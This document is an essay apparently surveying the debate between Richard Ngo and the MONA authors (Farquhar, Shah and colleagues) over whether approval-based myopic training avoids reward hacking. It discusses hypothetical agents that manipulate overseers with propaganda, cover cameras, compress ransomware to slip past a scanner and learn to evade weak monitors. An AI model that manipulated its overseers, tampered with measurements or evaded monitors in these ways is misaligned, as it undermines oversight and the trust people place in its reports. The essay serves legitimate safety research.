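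Removing the solutions on which the completions and the language-model judge disagreed about where the mistake was improved the labels. About 40% of the data remained, and a reward model trained on it found mistakes about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. The completions were still useful for filtering, but improving on completions alone required a judge that looked at the steps themselves.

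## What critics and proponents conclude from the equivalence

Ngo accepts the equivalence and concludes that approval makes training much harder without any clear gain in safety. Farquhar and colleagues, who developed MONA, also accept it, but they conclude that an overseer should keep its approval well short of the kind of accuracy that makes the two methods equivalent.

The two sides agree on much else. Shah granted in 2020 that if people can specify the reward correctly, having to give approval is a significant handicap, because the overseer must work out consequences that the agent could have discovered for itself. Ngo granted that nobody can wait decades to score an action, so training an agent to plan that far ahead requires forecasts under either method. Neither expects myopic training to make an agent think myopically.

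Ngo's essay is still the main statement of the case against. Farquhar and colleagues cite it and thank Ngo for conversations about the failures of myopia. The AXRP podcast interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (2025) lists only the MONA paper and Ngo's essay as research discussed.

### Why Ngo thinks approval is either weak or dangerous

Ngo's argument has three premises:

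1. An agent can compete with agents trained on outcomes only if its overseer judges accurately how much each action helps.
2. To judge that, she has to predict what the action will lead to and evaluate the result.
3. Predictions detailed enough to guide useful plans are also detailed enough for harmful plans to influence her.

If all three are true, approval is either too inaccurate to train a competitive agent or accurate enough to bring back the dangers of training on outcomes.

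Ngo uses the game of Go to support the premise about competition. A short program can determine who has won, and that was enough reward to train AlphaGo. With approval as the reward instead, an overseer would have had to understand the advantages of each move before AlphaGo could learn it, which Ngo thinks would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades. In general, the overseer has to foresee every mechanism she wants the agent to use, so she must be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps by a wide margin.

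He also thinks that waiting for outcomes is more practical than it sounds. He expects most training to happen in simulation, and developers can reward a deployed agent for something it did a week or a month ago. Many consequences show up within minutes, as when an agent takes a wrong turn and has to go back. But he considers the argument weaker for agents that only propose ideas, such as scientific theories, and he would think better of approval if reinforcement learning turned out to be bad at assigning credit over long periods.

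This premise is very strong for Go, where the reward is right. Where the reward is wrong, the premise's strength depends on what the agents are competing for. In MONA's test-writing task, the agent from ordinary training got a higher measured reward, but the MONA agent wrote better code. A customer would prefer the MONA agent, while a developer who could see only the measured reward would pick the ordinary one.

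Shah and Ngo came to see the second premise as their main disagreement. Shah thinks people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb, and predict consequences only when they face something new. For example, most people reject killing one person to save five others with the organs, and Shah doubts that they reach this judgment by forecasting the results and rating them. An overseer could also disapprove of an action without forecasting and rating its results. Farquhar and colleagues likewise suggest that a model could approve of steps that show good reasoning or practical sense.

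Shah was answering a comment in which Ngo accepted that approval is a natural kind of feedback when it is clear what the agent should do and the overseer only has to push it in that direction. But Ngo argued that nobody knows the value of each action in an untried strategy. He expected overseers of highly capable agents, in practice, to predict outcomes, rate them and convert the ratings into scores for actions, in which case they could skip the prediction and look at the actual outcomes. He said he would find it compelling if somebody could explain how to supervise an agent to a superhuman level at a task like Go without valuing outcomes, perhaps by rewarding good steps of thought, but he thought this would be very hard.

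Ngo is right about capability, because a rule against killing for organs can keep an agent from doing harm but won't help it design a rocket engine. MONA mostly relies on forecasts too, since its approval is an estimate of how useful an action will be later. That doesn't mean the overseer might as well judge actions by their outcomes, because her forecast may be more accurate if she sees the outcomes only through a reward or a camera that the agent can fool.

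### The novel and the rocket

Ngo defends the third premise with the example of an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and fills it with pro-AI propaganda. If the overseer predicts the propaganda when she scores the first paragraph, the propaganda influences her a little and she gives a slightly higher score. Training then reinforces the thinking that produced the paragraph, including the plan to manipulate her.

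She might predict that the novel will contain propaganda without predicting the wording. Ngo answers that she wouldn't know whether the propaganda helps the book sell, so she would have to analyse it closely enough to work out its effects. He also assumes that she can't tell in advance which passages will manipulate her. If she could, myopic training would have no advantage, because she could penalize those passages through an ordinary reward.

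If the overseer's forecast is instead too rough to reproduce the propaganda, Ngo thinks it would also be too rough for most useful work, such as approving the right nuts and bolts for a rocket months before the agent needs them. He considers engineering more "brittle" than persuasion. A bolt of slightly the wrong size is useless, while a slightly different sentence may persuade just as well. If so, as an overseer's forecasts get rougher, she will lose the ability to judge rockets while propaganda can still persuade her.

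The novel is dangerous only if the overseer predicts the propaganda in detail without recognizing it as propaganda. If she recognizes it, she can mark the paragraph down without working out how many readers it would persuade, unless she has decided to score by expected sales alone. If she doesn't foresee it, it can't raise her score. An honest novelist might also write the same first paragraph, in which case an overseer who judged only the text would score both agents equally, and training would not favour the manipulative one. Running a copy of the agent would expose her to the propaganda, but Farquhar and colleagues think this outcome-based way of constructing approval loses most of the benefit.

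The example also depends on the harm being a form of persuasion. Forecasting a persuasive text can persuade the forecaster. An overseer can picture the whole hack in Camera Dropbox, including the covered camera, and still judge it clearly, as long as she isn't only forecasting what the system will record. Ngo's third premise is therefore plausible for agents that work by influencing people, but much less plausible for agents that tamper with instruments.

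The rocket is the weaker example because the agent could help the overseer identify the right bolt, which Ngo assumes she has to foresee by herself. Engineers draw up a design before they order parts. The agent could likewise spend its first steps on a design and the reasons for it, and the overseer could then approve parts that match.

That detail can mislead her, however. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that letting the agent explain its actions makes single-step hacks more likely. In an older online discussion of approval-based training, one participant imagined an agent searching for plans that serve a malicious goal but look good with an ordinary explanation. Another replied that further training should favour a similar agent that cares more about looking good and less about the malicious goal, since it would earn more approval. This reply holds if pursuing the malicious goal lowers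 the agent's approval, but training does not select against a malicious plan that looks exactly as good as an honest one.

### Why the proponents stop short of exact approval

Farquhar and colleagues are concerned with flawed rewards that nobody can fix because nobody can detect the flaws. They expect AI systems to become capable enough for this to happen, and propose training agents only towards plans that the overseer understands and expects to be good. They compare the overseer's understanding to a spotlight at night. Research on better oversight tries to widen the beam, while MONA gives the agent no incentive to leave it.

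On this view, the equivalence describes an extreme that no developer should choose. As approval comes closer to outcome-based training, the overseer needs to understand less about why a plan works. The MONA team later advised using feedback about the future only where a trusted person can imagine how a plan would work and approve of it.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that, under this restriction, MONA will miss moves like AlphaGo's move 37, whose purpose people understood only afterwards. An overseer who spent weeks studying the position might have approved the move in advance, and MONA allows that much work on a single score. So how much the method gives up depends partly on how much effort the overseer puts into each approval.

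Whether it is worth losing some plans to avoid others depends on how good the lost plans are, how bad the avoided ones are, and how likely training is to find each. In the camera example, suppose approval teaches the agent to push one box, for an intended value of 0.99, while ordinary training finds some strategy that nobody understands, which is either a discovery or a hack. The table shows how likely a discovery must be for ordinary training to do better on average.

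| Intended value of the discovery | Intended value of the hack | Chance of a discovery needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | −1.01 | 80% |
| 1.50 | 0 | 66% |
| 10 | −1.01 | 18% |
| 10 | −100 | 92% |

The top row uses the values of Detour and of the original hack. In the second row, the hack achieves nothing but does no harm, and ordinary training must still produce a discovery about two times in three to be worthwhile. A large enough discovery justifies the risk of ordinary training when hacks are mild, but not when they are catastrophic.

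In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues judged that hacks had done limited harm so far. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time and advised developers to try better monitoring first. They made an exception for safety properties so important that even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable, because training an agent against a weak monitor can teach it to fail in ways the monitor misses. They compared this to the way a weak antibiotic selects for resistant bacteria.

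A developer who accepts a less capable agent may still lose business to one who doesn't. Farquhar hopes that a coalition could form behind designs that are good enough, as long as people are confident they can still have the nice things they want. He calls this a gamble. It relies on developers not always having to match the most capable agent, so it avoids Ngo's first premise without refuting it.

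The team also points out that chatbot developers already do something similar when they train each reply on human ratings. Chatbots' success is some evidence that approval can produce useful systems, but writing a single reply usually requires much less foresight than building a rocket.

### Whether an overseer can judge more than she could do

The proponents' case depends on the overseer being able to approve of plans that she couldn't have made, since otherwise she might as well act herself. A commenter on the post by Farquhar and colleagues raised this objection about overseers that are AI models. Training an agent on such a model's approval would be worthwhile only if the agent found good actions that the overseer would have missed. The agent might instead copy what the overseer would have done, or choose actions that sound impressive but are useless.

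One of MONA's developers replied that the experiments showed the last of these, because the agents' scores by the designers' standards rose during training in both language-model tasks. If agent and overseer start as the same model, any improvement takes the agent beyond what the overseer could have done. But the developer conceded that some of the reward depended on whether code passed the tests and whether loan decisions were correct, rather than on an AI overseer's feedback. In the programming task, the agent also started with instructions to program badly, so the overseer was stronger than the agent. The experiments show that agents can improve under MONA, but they give little evidence of how much of the improvement came from judgement alone.

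Another commenter expected an agent trained over a trillion small actions to learn to impress its judges without getting anything done. Shah replied with the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. A careless overseer might approve of clicking the "Menu" link, but she would then see the menu and should approve of going back and clicking "Book". Shah expected the agent to sometimes click the wrong link but still get the table. He did not say how it would compare with an agent trained on outcomes. He also recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each click, a small amount of hindsight that he thought was safe and likely to prevent many silly mistakes.

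For longer tasks, a third commenter proposed having AI models debate which of two next steps is better until a human rater is convinced. The rater would prefer several steps she can follow to one large step she can't, even if the large step is correct, so the scheme in effect penalizes the agent for being hard to understand. The commenter admitted that the rater might eventually become too confused to give useful feedback, but thought it easier to fool someone about the end result of a task that takes weeks than about a single step.

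Shah had already suggested debate in 2020, along with *iterated amplification*, which builds a stronger overseer by breaking a hard judgement into parts that people and models can handle. In a debate, the judge and one agent can together oversee the other agent. This overseer can know more than the agent it trains but is too slow to do the agent's job. The agent can therefore be better than any human without being better than its overseer. It could still find new strategies, as long as the overseer would have found them with enough time.

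Ngo answered that he had been assuming an overseer smarter than the agent. He had already said that he expected debates about actions to go much better if the judge could see what the actions led to. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) provides some support for that expectation, though it concerns agents working in long loops rather than agents trained on approval. It tested whether a better judge would be enough to supervise AI agents on open-ended tasks and concluded that it was not, probably because in some areas the limit is what the judge can see, not how good the judge is. So a more intelligent overseer may not help much if she gets all her information from the agent.

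Shah's position has shifted since then. In 2020 he responded to the objection that the approach was uncompetitive partly by suggesting that the overseer could watch the whole episode before scoring each action. The MONA paper, of which he is the senior author, rules out approval based on an action's observed consequences and accepts the loss of performance. He also conceded in 2020 that for an agent more powerful than its overseer, myopic training might be little better than ordinary training at producing the right behaviour in new situations. The MONA paper is about agents whose strategies people can't follow, and it relies on the overseer's ability to judge their individual steps.

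Training the overseer to be more accurate can also undo the protection. One commenter suggested that a trusted, weaker model could make the decisions while a stronger model learned to give advice the weaker one approves of. A member of the team pointed out that if developers also train the weaker model to succeed at the task, it will learn to accept whatever the stronger one advises because the advice works, whether or not it understands why.

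### Where the two sides disagree about the facts

Much of the dispute comes down to how often an overseer can foresee good plans without also being taken in by bad ones. Four plans from this debate show the possibilities:

| Plan | What the overseer foresees | Effect of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Build a rocket from a design she has checked | How the plan works and why it is good | The agent learns a useful plan |
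| Play AlphaGo's 37th move | No benefit | The agent misses a good plan |
| Compress ransomware so that a scanner misses it | No benefit | The agent doesn't learn the hack |
| Write a novel with propaganda that persuades her as she predicts it | The propaganda, which she fails to recognize | The agent learns to manipulate |

Ngo expects an overseer who can handle the rocket to also be fooled by the novel. The proponents expect most dangerous plans to resemble the compressed ransomware. Farquhar and colleagues reason that opaque strategies usually have drawbacks, such as the effort of compression or the time lost covering the camera, and that an overseer who can't see the benefit gives the agent nothing to offset them.

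Critics and proponents could be right about different dangers. As Ngo argues, a rough forecast weakens persuasion less than it weakens engineering, so he has a good case where the agent gets a high score by influencing the overseer's opinions. His case is weaker for concealment, because the overseer can't reward a benefit that comes from something she doesn't notice.

It is less clear how much an agent loses by using only strategies the overseer can understand. One reader of the post by Farquhar and colleagues asked whether even a benign superhuman agent would routinely make plans that no human could conceive of. If so, agents would have to forgo more and more good plans like the 37th move as they improved. According to the post, though, an agent can carry out understandable strategies faster and on a larger scale than people can, and can explain new ones. This would cover much useful work,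 but not a strategy whose explanation is too long or too strange for the overseer to follow.

Some plans work reliably although nobody knows why. In the older discussion of approval-based training, one participant suggested that an overseer could approve of such a plan after checking its record herself. But if the record consists of measured rewards, a successful hack will also have an excellent record, so she would need an independent way to check the results.

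No experiment has yet measured how the two kinds of plan compare. MONA's tasks were designed to contain hacks. When a commenter asked for a comparison on tasks not designed to contain them, one of the developers agreed it was needed. The team had tried more realistic settings but struggled to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. The developer expected this to have become easier, but the core team had moved on to other projects.

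Heath similarly sees the remaining problem as building learned approval that has enough foresight to be useful but doesn't allow reward hacking again. He trained his own agents too briefly to tell whether this is possible. Testing Ngo's claim would require making an overseer more capable in stages and separately counting the useful and harmful plans she newly approves at each stage.
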